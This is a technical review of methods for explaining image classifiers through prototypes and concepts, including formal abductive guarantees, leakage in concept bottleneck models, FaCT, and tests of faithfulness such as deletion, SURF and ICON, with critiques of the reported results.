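The explanation shows the user the prototypes with the highest activations, each beside the part of the image that looks like it.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use an invented example to show how such an explanation can mislead. A network with five prototypes tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

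| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, first picture | Activation, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first picture scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 for "emperor" and 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 for "royal", so the network predicts "royal". The second scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network predicts "emperor". In both pictures, the strongest prototype is the royal beak, with an activation of 8. An explanation that shows only the strongest prototype would be the same for both pictures, even though the predicted classes differ.

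### How bounds give a guarantee

An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about a picture's internal representation that guarantees the same class for every picture that shares them. This guarantee is broader than that of the concept-based sets, which covers only one picture's embedding with some concepts erased.

The simplest version lists activations from the highest down. Every activation left off the list must then lie between zero and the lowest value on it. In the penguin example, the lead of "royal" over "emperor" is

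lead = 10·(royal beak) + 15·(crests) − 10·(emperor beak) − 10·(neck patch) − 2·(belly).

If the explanation lists only the royal beak, the other activations can be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crests are at 0 and the other three are at 8, which gives a lead of 80 − 80 − 80 − 16 = −96. The royal beak is therefore not enough.

The next activation on the list is the neck patch, at 3. The remaining activations can be at most 3, so the lead is at least 80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14. The royal beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3 therefore guarantee "royal". The neck patch is evidence for the other class, but its low value rules out a high emperor beak activation. The explanation does not apply to the second picture, where the neck patch is at 7.

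With more than two classes, the method repeats this sum for each rival class. This is the same worst-value check that works for any weighted sum, so it needs no solver, whereas the guarantees for pixels do.

Soria and colleagues also derive bounds from distances. The distances between prototypes are known in advance, and the triangle inequality limits where a patch can be:

|*d*(patch, *p*) − *d*(*p*, *q*)| ≤ *d*(patch, *q*) ≤ *d*(patch, *p*) + *d*(*p*, *q*).

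If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at distance 5 from the emperor beak, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak, so it cannot closely resemble both beaks. A third method uses two distances at once. If two prototypes are 5 apart and a patch is 3 from one and 4 from the other, the patch must lie within 2.4 of a known point on the line between them.

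This kind of explanation is a set of pairs, each made up of a patch and a prototype. The search adds pairs, closest first, until the predicted class beats every rival class even in the worst case. It then tries to delete each pair in turn. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of pairs, which is far slower than the exponential growth possible with pixel methods.

The guarantee is sound because the bounds include every value a picture could produce. But they also include values no picture could produce, so a pair may stay in the explanation only because the bounds are loose. The sets are therefore minimal for this check, but not necessarily under the strict definition.

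### What the guarantee costs

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average explanation size. For all datasets except CIFAR-10, the figures for pairs come from five pictures per class.

| Dataset | Highest activations needed | Pairs needed, correct predictions | Pairs needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
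| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 6.2 | none in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 41.4 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 896.6 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 239.3 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

The pairs in the table come from the triangle inequality. The third method did worse on digits, averaging 675 pairs, and was too slow for the datasets with larger images.

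On every dataset except MNIST, the ten strongest prototypes do not on average guarantee the class. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations for these networks are misleading, but the averages do not quite support "nearly all". For correctly labelled cars, guaranteeing the class took 12.3 activations on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. An explanation that doesn't guarantee the class also isn't always misleading, because the activations that would change the prediction may never occur in a real picture.

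For birds, explanations of wrong predictions average 98,000 pairs, which is every possible pairing of the 49 patches with the 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that the explanations are useful only for correct predictions, and suggest using their size as a sign of uncertainty. But an average exactly at the maximum is suspicious, because most pairs join a patch to a prototype that is nothing like it, and dropping one of those should hardly loosen any bound that matters. Perhaps the search never reached a guarantee for these pictures and returned every pair. It would also help to compare explanation size with the gap between the two highest class scores, which takes much less computation and may be just as good a sign of uncertainty.

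Even the 671 pairs for a correctly labelled bird are far too many to read. Soria and colleagues concede this and treat it as a finding about the networks, whose decisions can be guaranteed only with a great many components. For most of these datasets, an explanation short enough to read does not guarantee the decision.

Training also does not give the prototypes names. Soria and colleagues added labels such as "royal beak" to make their example easier to follow. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often find prototypes unclear, and that a single prototype can mix several concepts. In two examples in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), the strongest prototypes of a ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer responded mostly to the background instead of the bird. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025)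 lists further criticisms, including that compression artefacts in a picture can disrupt the comparison with prototypes.

Many newer prototype networks compare directions instead of distances, and *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the bounds to them. If a patch has cosine *a* with one prototype, and that prototype has cosine *b* with a second, the patch's cosine with the second is within √(1 − *a*²) · √(1 − *b*²) of *ab*. Concept strengths are cosines too, so in principle the same bound could give guarantees in terms of named concepts, but it would be very loose at the low cosines common in CLIP's space. For example, cosines of 0.2 and 0.3 allow any value from −0.87 to 0.99.

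### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts named in advance, such as "red wing", and then predicts the class from those scores. Training usually rewards accuracy on both the concepts and the class. A user can read the scores, correct one that looks wrong and see whether the predicted class changes.

This should make abductive and contrastive explanations easy to compute, because one can change a concept's score directly. If the second part computes weighted sums, the exact checks for such sums also apply. However, the scores may not reliably represent the concepts they are meant to measure.

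A score leaks if it carries information that the concept itself does not. Suppose cardinals and summer tanagers both have red wings, and a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.95 for cardinals and 0.85 for tanagers. The second part can then tell the species apart from this score alone, although the true answer is "yes" for both. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

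*I*(score; class) > *I*(true concept; class),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In a second kind, the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than the true labels do.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent either kind. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training requires each score to predict its concept but lets the score contain other information too. A score could encode the whole picture and still meet the requirement.

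### Where the accuracy comes from

The standard test for these models is the bird dataset CUB, for which they use 112 concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the concepts reveal about the species by training classifiers on the true concept labels of each picture, without the picture. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of popular bottleneck models is above 70%. The labels are noisy because one person labelled each picture, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models use something besides the concepts.

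The usual training labels encourage models to infer concepts from cues to the species. To reduce noise, researchers give every picture of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If most pictures of a species show grey legs, a picture with hidden legs also gets the label "grey legs". These labels match the labels of individual pictures in only 82% of cases, so a model that predicted only the concepts visible in a picture would score about 82%. The models score about 95%, which they can do only by using such cues. The explanation implies the reverse order, in which the models infer the species from the concepts.

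Saralajew and colleagues then looked for ways class information gets in, one of which bypasses the concept scores. In a concept embedding model, each concept has a list of numbers as well as a score. The second part of the model uses the lists, so a user who reads only the scores does not have all the evidence the model used. Such a model classified 76.9% of pictures correctly, but a new classifier trained only on its scores reached 69.7%. The gap was wider when the training labels described individual pictures, at 67.5% against 52.2%.

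Class information also gets into the scores themselves, mostly through parts of the picture unrelated to the concept. Scores from a ResNet50, whose features draw on most of the picture, were enough to identify 72% of the birds. Scores from a network that computes each one from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels were enough to identify 43%, close to what the true labels support. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% to 90.4%. The two networks may differ in more than the area they draw on, so these figures don't measure the effect of that area exactly.

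Restricting the area does not ensure that the network uses the right part of the bird. For concepts about the head, the strongest patch was near the head in 80% of cases. For concepts about the body, it was near the body in only 18%, because the network often used the head instead. The head is a good clue to the species, and because every picture of a species had the same labels, any clue to the species predicts every concept. Training on labels for individual pictures made the figures more even, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

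Blurring the relevant part of the bird gave the clearest result. In the concept embedding model, this changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score, which serves as the explanation, by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was about 0.017 larger than the one from blurring a random area.

### Measuring and repairing leakage

Several tests try to measure leakage directly:

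- *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) estimates how much more each score reveals about the class, and about the other concepts, than the true labels do.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) predicts the class from the least relevant concepts. If their scores work better than their true labels, they must be carrying something else.
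- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the pictures and retrains the model. The labels then say nothing about the picture or its class, so a model that still classifies well must get its information another way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a popular model that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

A low score on such a test can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used the first of these measures on four designs and found almost no leakage in one, the energy-based model. This model predicts the class from the picture instead of the concepts, so its decision did not depend on the concept scores, and they contained little extra information.

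Almudévar and colleagues propose closing the gap in the training objective with a term that penalises any difference between a concept's score and a fixed value that depends only on the concept's label, such as 3 for pictures with red wings and −3 for pictures without. If training succeeds, all red-winged birds have about the same score, so the score cannot distinguish cardinals from tanagers. The fixed values also make users' corrections better defined. In an ordinary bottleneck model, setting a concept to "certainly present" would require an infinite score, so researchers use a high value from the training data, typically the 95th percentile. The added term cannot fix misleading labels, however. If every picture of a species has the same labels, a network can meet the new requirement by recognising the species rather than the individual concepts.

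Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the goal of removing all leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects a concept. To encourage this, he adds a training term for the classification error that remains when every concept has its true value:

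extra term = average of loss(prediction with all concepts set to their true values, true class).

He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a hybrid model whose second part also receives 500 numbers with no assigned meaning. The hybrid model's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a strict model limited to the 22 concepts. The concept scores were about equally accurate in both, and correcting them still improved the hybrid model's predictions. Of the five inputs with the highest weights for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different starting points. Without the extra term, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 with the strict one.

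These results show that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections. They are weaker evidence that the 22 concepts explain its decisions, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The 500 unnamed numbers presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, but an explanation that lists only concepts omits them. The hybrid design makes their influence easy to check. One can set all 22 concepts to neutral values, leave the 500 numbers as they are, and count how many predictions stay the same. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but want researchers to find its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

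### Keeping and removing a few concepts

Another weakness of bottleneck models with many concepts is that a trained final layer can recover the class from almost any set of directions, as the controls with random words showed. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the final layer with a second bottleneck for text. One part of the model scores the concepts in the picture, and another scores how strongly each concept relates to a class name. The model sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the five largest products for each class. These products are the concepts' contributions, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

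To test whether the leading concepts mattered, they kept only the three with the largest contributions, or removed those three and kept the rest. As a control, they did the same with three random concepts that had contributed positively. The table gives the model's accuracy on ImageNet and CUB:

| Concepts used | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Only the top three | 79.2% | 72.6% |
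| Only three random ones | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| All except the top three | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| All except three random ones | 47.8% | 27.2% |

Keeping the top three concepts is close to an abductive test, and removing them is close to a contrastive one. But the number is fixed at three instead of being the fewest needed for each picture, and average accuracy does not show which individual predictions changed. The result also follows partly from how the class score is calculated. The score is a sum of the concepts' contributions, so even if every concept had the wrong name, keeping the largest contributions would usually preserve the winning class and removing them would usually eliminate its lead.

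In a second experiment, on the concepts' names, Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts that an object detector had found in each picture. Accuracy rose to 87.1% on ImageNet and 83.2% on CUB, but was only 81.1% and 53.5% when they shuffled which label belonged to which concept. The improvement therefore depended on matching concepts to labels.

The concept labels may have revealed the true class, though. For the training pictures, Shi and colleagues had the detector search only for concepts associated with each picture's true class. If they labelled the test pictures the same way, raising those scores would favour the true class whether or not the concepts meant what their names suggest. In a fairer test, the detector would search every picture for the same concepts.

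They also replaced all of a picture's concept scores with yes-or-no labels, which cut accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 49.4%. They attribute the drop to concepts that the detector missed and to the loss of information about strength. A drop would also be expected if the scores carried information beyond the concepts themselves.

### Contributions that add up: FaCT

FaCT, short for "faithful concept traces", extracts its concepts from the network instead of taking them from a list. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, start with a B-cos network, a type of classifier whose layers have no constant terms. For an input *x*, each unit in a layer computes

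output = (*w* · *x*) · |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(*B* − 1),

where *w* is a weight vector of length 1 and *B* is a fixed number greater than 1. For any given picture, the cosine is just a number, so the layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Several layers in a row multiply it by the product of their matrices.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts between two layers. The later layers receive only the activations that it rebuilds, so whatever it fails to capture cannot affect the decision. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions:

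class score = Σ (amount of concept *j* × its weight for this picture).

Applying the same arithmetic backwards from a concept to the pixels gives each concept a heat map whose values add up to that concept's amount. Inserting the autoencoder reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

Concept contributions that sum exactly to the output do not show what the output would be without a concept, because the weights depend on the picture. For example, consider a single unit with *B* = 2, *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and concept amounts of 3 and 4. The cosine is 1, so the output is 5, and the concepts contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the first concept leaves (0, 4), which lowers the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 2.56, a drop of 2.44 compared with the concept's contribution of 1.8. Contributions are a good guide to which concepts to test, but testing them still requires removing them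 and running the remaining layers.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution. The class score and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by gradients or other common measures of importance. At an earlier layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed a few concepts that were active in every decision. These concepts may act as the constant terms that the design leaves out. A concept that is always present does little to explain why a picture belongs to one class rather than another, however large its contribution.

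To measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different pictures, they introduced the C²-score. For each picture, they average the features of the vision encoder DINOv2 over the area that the concept's heat map marks. They then compare these averages between pictures:

consistency = Σ *s*(*x*) · *s*(*y*) · cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*y*)), over all pairs of different pictures *x* and *y*,

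where *e* is the average and *s* is the concept's share of activation in that picture. The C²-score is the mean consistency of all concepts minus that of a random heat map. It was 0.37 for FaCT on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network. The score measures agreement according to DINOv2, so it would miss a distinction that DINOv2 does not make.

In a study, 38 volunteers rated how easily they could see a meaning in each concept, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the network's channels, and their ratings tended to agree with the C²-score. Adding the heat maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. This may overstate the gain, because the analysis singled out concepts that had scored poorly without heat maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second rating anyway. The study did not test whether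 the explanations helped people predict the network's decisions.

FaCT's concepts have no names, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP to find candidate names. In one example, the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Four concepts contributed to both classes, including ones named "balls" and "jerseys". A concept named "volleyball" contributed only to the volleyball class, and one named "basketball" only to the basketball class. The shared concepts show why the network confused the two sports, but the names of the other two nearly repeat the class names. For a contrastive explanation, one would remove the "volleyball" concept, rerun the remaining layers and check whether the label changes to "basketball".

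## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The search accepts {sea, freight} as a contrastive explanation because erasing both concepts changes the class. Repeating that check with the same concept vectors and eraser would confirm only that the program runs correctly. Testing whether the explanation is faithful requires something the search did not use, such as a random control, an edited photograph or a network whose decision rule is already known. The easiest tests need only the embeddings, so it makes sense to start with them.

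### Deleting and inserting concepts

Many methods return a ranking of concepts instead of a set. The usual test of a ranking is concept deletion, which removes the concepts from the embeddings in order of importance and measures the network's accuracy after each removal. Concept insertion starts with a blank embedding and adds the concepts in the same order. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, define the scores as areas:

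deletion score = area above the accuracy curve as concepts are removed

insertion score = area below the accuracy curve as concepts are added

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly under deletion and recover quickly under insertion. For the car with wheels, road and windows, two rankings give these scores:

| Ranking | Deletion score | Insertion score |
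|---|---|---|
| wheels, road, windows | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| road, windows, wheels | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The ranking that starts with the wheels scores best on both measures, as it should. But 0.50 is the highest deletion score any ranking can reach here, because no single removal changes the prediction. A low score can therefore result from the network having several sufficient sets of evidence rather than from a wrong ranking. Scores are comparable only between rankings for the same network and pictures.

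The curves also test only one set per step. With the better ranking, insertion tests {wheels}, {wheels, road} and all three concepts, so it doesn't show that {road, windows} suffices. Abductive and contrastive explanations can identify sets that the curves miss, but these sets have in effect already passed an insertion or deletion test. A further test is informative only if it uses a different eraser or compares the set with random sets that change the embedding by the same amount.

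FACE is also a method for extracting concepts. It uses the same factorisation as CRAFT, *A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ, but adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions:

½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ · KL(prediction from *A* ‖ prediction from *UW*ᵀ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical. The penalty is needed because rebuilding activations from concepts can itself change a model's predictions. Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40% before they deleted anything.

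They compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an earlier factorisation method, using 25 concepts per class:

| Dataset | Score | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 classes | insertion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | deletion | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| CelebA, 4 face attributes | insertion | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CelebA, 4 face attributes | deletion | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

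The insertion scores favour FACE partly because its objective rewards rebuilt embeddings that preserve the prediction, and once every concept is back, the embedding is the rebuilt one. The deletion scores on CelebA are low because, with all the concepts removed, the head predicts the same class for every picture, which is right for about a quarter of them if the four classes are equally common. So even a curve that dropped straight to 25% would score only about 0.75.

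It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes. In one ImageNet experiment, the divergence averaged 0.302 at every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and rose at larger values, reaching 1.74 at 10⁵. A λ of 10⁻²⁵ is effectively no penalty, so a λ of 10⁻⁵, which Bhusal and colleagues used in later ImageNet tests, had no visible effect on the divergence it was meant to reduce. This is hard to reconcile with their report elsewhere that a penalty of this size clearly improves both scores. FACE's advantage may come from how it starts and runs the factorisation.

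A better average score also doesn't show which explanation of a particular class is right. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's leading concept showed hair, ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed other facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's concept to be what the network uses, but FACE's deletion score on that dataset was only slightly higher than CRAFT's.

### The case against deletion

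Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion does not properly measure faithfulness because it has the same problems as erasure. Setting a concept to zero may leave traces of it or damage neighbouring concepts, and the altered input may be unlike anything the network has seen. They cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods by changing how the model behaved only on unrealistic inputs.

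They also found that researchers who propose a new method tend to evaluate it with a new measure. Researchers tested ACE by painting regions grey, later methods by filling regions in or masking them, and CRAFT by setting concepts to zero in the embedding. Scores from such different tests can't be compared.

Unrealistic inputs are less of a concern for the linear heads that Canizales and colleagues explain. Kumar and Ahuja also did not include deletion in their experiments, so their case against it is based on argument and on earlier work with pixels. It is easy to check whether deletion can distinguish real concepts from random ones, and anyone who uses it should do so.

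### Predicting the output from the explanation

Their alternative does not change the embedding. If an explanation is faithful, a simple surrogate should be able to compute the network's output from it. Two earlier measures work this way. ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and runs the network's own head on the result. The measure for ConceptSHAP, another extraction method, trains a small network with about a million weights to do the rebuilding. Kumar and Ahuja object that no reader could follow such calculations, and that both measures ignore the importance scores, which are half of what the reader sees.

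Their own measure, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), uses only a weighted sum:

surrogate's score for class *i* = Σ (importance of concept *k* for class *i*) × (amount of concept *k*).

It compares this with the network's output for every class, not just the winner:

score error = average of |network's score − surrogate's score| over all pictures and classes

probability error = average over pictures of ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ|

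Suppose the network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.7 for "ship", 0.2 for "truck" and 0.1 for "plane", and the surrogate assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Both predict "ship", but the probability error is 0.1. Such errors matter for contrastive questions because an explanation that gets the runner-up wrong cannot show why the network ranked "ship" above "truck".

To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of a ResNet-50 whose relative quality they knew. The perfect one used the weights of the network's last layer as its concepts and importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. These were the probability errors, where lower should mean more faithful:

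| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure could not detect random importances. ConceptSHAP's measure gave the completely random explanation its best score, which shows that a trained surrogate can compensate for a poor explanation. The ConceptSHAP measure's failure on the perfect explanation may be partly due to training, which began with an unusually high learning rate.

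SURF passes this check, but the check favors it because the surrogate has the same form as the network's last layer. Copying that layer into the explanation guarantees a perfect score, yet the resulting explanation would be useless to a person. It would have one concept per class, and the concept for "ship" would be whatever direction the last layer uses to score ships. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a measure of how well people understand the concepts.

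### What the benchmark found

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven extraction methods on the same kind of network, which sorted pictures into 101 classes. Each method could use five concepts per class, except sparse autoencoders, which could use the equivalent total across all classes.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Probability error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
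| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions instead of one, which lets five concepts carry more information. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, since even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about a fifth of the probability. On a VGG11 network, its error was 0.567 and it matched the top class only 62.4% of the time. For a network that estimates people's ages, its surrogate differed from the network's answer by 3.67 years on average, while the network missed the true age by 5.14 years.

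Their main explanation is that most of the methods extract each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. Concepts learned from ships may describe a picture of a chair badly, so the surrogate gives that picture a poor "ship" score. Adding concepts reliably helped only MCD and HU-MCD. The HU-MCD paper had used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, but under SURF, this held only when both methods had few concepts.

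Some of the poor results may come from the linear surrogate's own assumptions. The weighted sum treats each importance score as a number of points per unit of concept, but ICE's and CRAFT's scores weren't designed as weights. ICE uses TCAV scores, which give the share of pictures with positive sensitivity, and CRAFT's scores measure how much of the variation in the output a concept accounts for. For MCD, however, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the head's own weights, so they had the right scale.

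The probability error depends strongly on the scale of the scores. If the network's scores for three classes are 4, 0 and 0 and the surrogate's are 1, 0 and 0, the order of the classes is the same but the error is 0.39. The check with random importances shows the same effect, since the surrogate picked the network's top class 97.5% of the time but its probability error was almost as high as for a completely random explanation.

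It would be fairer to multiply each surrogate's scores by one fitted number before measuring the error, but some methods would still do poorly. The order in which a surrogate ranks all 101 classes does not depend on scale, and its correlation with the network's order was only 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and at most 0.15 for the rest. Comparing rankings may still be too harsh, because Kumar and Ahuja trained the network in a way that pushes the scores of all the wrong classes together, which leaves their order partly to chance.

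SURF also assumes that the effects of concepts add up, so it applies only to the last layer. Because it never changes a concept, it can't show whether the network uses the sea or something that always appears with it. Deletion changes the concept, but it may produce an unnatural embedding. The two tests have different weaknesses, so an explanation that passes both deserves more trust than one that passes only one.

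### Removing the concept from the photograph

Neither test shows that "sea" in the embedding corresponds to sea in the picture. To test this, Canizales and colleagues edited the photographs directly. They removed sea and freight from ship pictures, racks and wildlife from deer pictures, drivers and parking from car pictures, and marshes and aquariums from frog pictures. They usually substituted a white background, though they put some ships on dirt or grass. After the edits, 96% of the pictures kept their class while the removed concepts kept a positive strength.

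This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the contrastive explanation covers only what happens at zero strength. After centring, positive strength means more of the concept than in the average picture. Canizales and colleagues report the sign of the strength but not its size, so the edits may have removed most of the "sea" without reaching the point where the class changes. One can find that point by lowering the strengths of "sea" and "freight" in the original embedding step by step. If the edits did not reach that point, the two results are compatible.

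Some of the edits could not have worked. A deer is wildlife, so any picture that still shows the deer also shows wildlife, and the strength should stay positive. The ships are a better test because a ship can stand on land.

Canizales and colleagues prefer the reading that the encoder fills in the water from context, but two others fit the result equally well. The vector named "sea" may represent something broader, such as everything to do with ships and harbours. Or the edit may have left a waterline, a reflection or spray that the encoder could still detect.

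Real photographs could decide between these readings. One would collect pictures of ships on water, ships on land, water without ships, and scenes with neither, in equal numbers so that ships and water are unrelated. Half of the pictures would serve to train a new water detector on the network's embeddings. The ships on land in the other half would then give different results under each reading:

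| Reading | Strength of the caption vector "sea" | New water detector |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder fills in water | high | mistakes them for ships on water |
| The vector is broader than its name | high | correctly finds no water |
| The edit was imperfect | low | correctly finds no water |

The photographs on land should show varied surroundings, and some of those on water should include a shore. Otherwise the detector could succeed by recognising grass or scaffolding. More than one reading may be true. Until someone runs this experiment, a broader vector seems at least as likely an explanation as an inference by the encoder, since it requires only that CLIP's vector for "sea" also represents things that captions often mention with the sea.

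### Concepts that occur together

If ships and the sea usually appear together, a method may credit one of them with the other's effect. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tackle this by measuring all the concepts at once. Their method, ICON, needs pictures with concept labels, and splits the variation in a layer's activations into shares:

share of each concept + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1,

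where the outcome is the correct answer for each picture. It works in two steps:

1. Find a weighted mix of the concepts and the outcome that varies as closely as possible with a weighted mix of the activations. Subtract what these mixes account for and repeat, until a new pair adds almost nothing.
2. Within each mix, let the variable with the largest weight explain as much as it can. Then credit each of the others, in order of weight, only with what is left.

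Suppose the "ship" score correlates at 0.8 with "sea" and 0.6 with "boat", and the two concepts correlate at 0.75 with each other. Alone, "sea" explains 64% of the variation in the score and "boat" explains 36%. But if "sea" is counted first, "boat" explains no further variation, so its share is zero.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images, for which they could compute the correct shares. Of 100 candidate concepts, 85 had no influence on the network's activations. As the correlation between these and the other 15 rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the 85 grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them grew by at most 20%. ICON was still far from exact, with an average error of 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had errors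 of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output itself, an ordinary regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled pictures.

They then applied ICON to two networks that analyse brain scans. One of them distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex and almost none of it to drinking once sex was accounted for, while a probe also pointed to several health measures. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's attribution, although a third of the advantage over guessing remained, and the smaller training sample may explain some of the drop.

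The other network estimated age. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in its output to true age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, such as the date of the scan, and left about 22% unexplained. The 77% is weaker evidence than it looks because, for a single output number, it is the squared correlation between estimated and true age, which will be high for any accurate network, whatever evidence it uses. ICON would have attributed variation to a listed shortcut before age only if the shortcut had correlated more strongly with the output than age did.

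A probe ranked age first, employment status second and sex third. Neither employment status nor sex passed a statistical test of whether the output still depends on a concept once age and the other leading concepts are known. The three concepts that passed were the ones ICON ranked highest after age. Blood pressure, which both methods had ranked fifth, narrowly missed the threshold. Rane and colleagues also compared the network's errors on unusual groups of people with its errors on matched controls and found no significant differences. However, they could not construct such a group for employment status, the concept on which the two methods disagreed most.

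Giving shared variation to the strongest variable reduces false alarms but can cause misses. If a network uses both "sea" and "boat", ICON may report only one of them. ICON also assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. If much of the variation is unexplained, this can mean either that the assumption is wrong or that a concept is missing. Because ICON analyzes activations without changing them, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. For explanations such as {taxi} and {civic}, ICON can show which to test first.

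### Reliability of each concept

An average over all concepts can hide one that does not work. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, therefore test each concept separately. They change selected regions of a picture, record how much each concept's score moves, and give more weight to changed pictures that are close to the original. A surrogate then learns to predict the movements from the changes. From this they derive five measures:

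- attribution accuracy, meaning whether the concept responds to the right part of the picture
- fidelity, meaning how well the surrogate predicts the concept's response
- faithfulness of the concept's response to the evidence
- stability under disturbances such as image artefacts
- consistency of the results

The method was applied to photographs of the retina, using concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One set of concept scores came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the other from a vision-language model. MedSAM located the concepts better and had the highest fidelity, with an *R*² of 0.85, meaning the surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation in the explained model's responses. The vision-language model did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and on stability under some artefacts. Neither source was best for every concept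 and measure, so a single trust score for a whole explanation would have been misleading.

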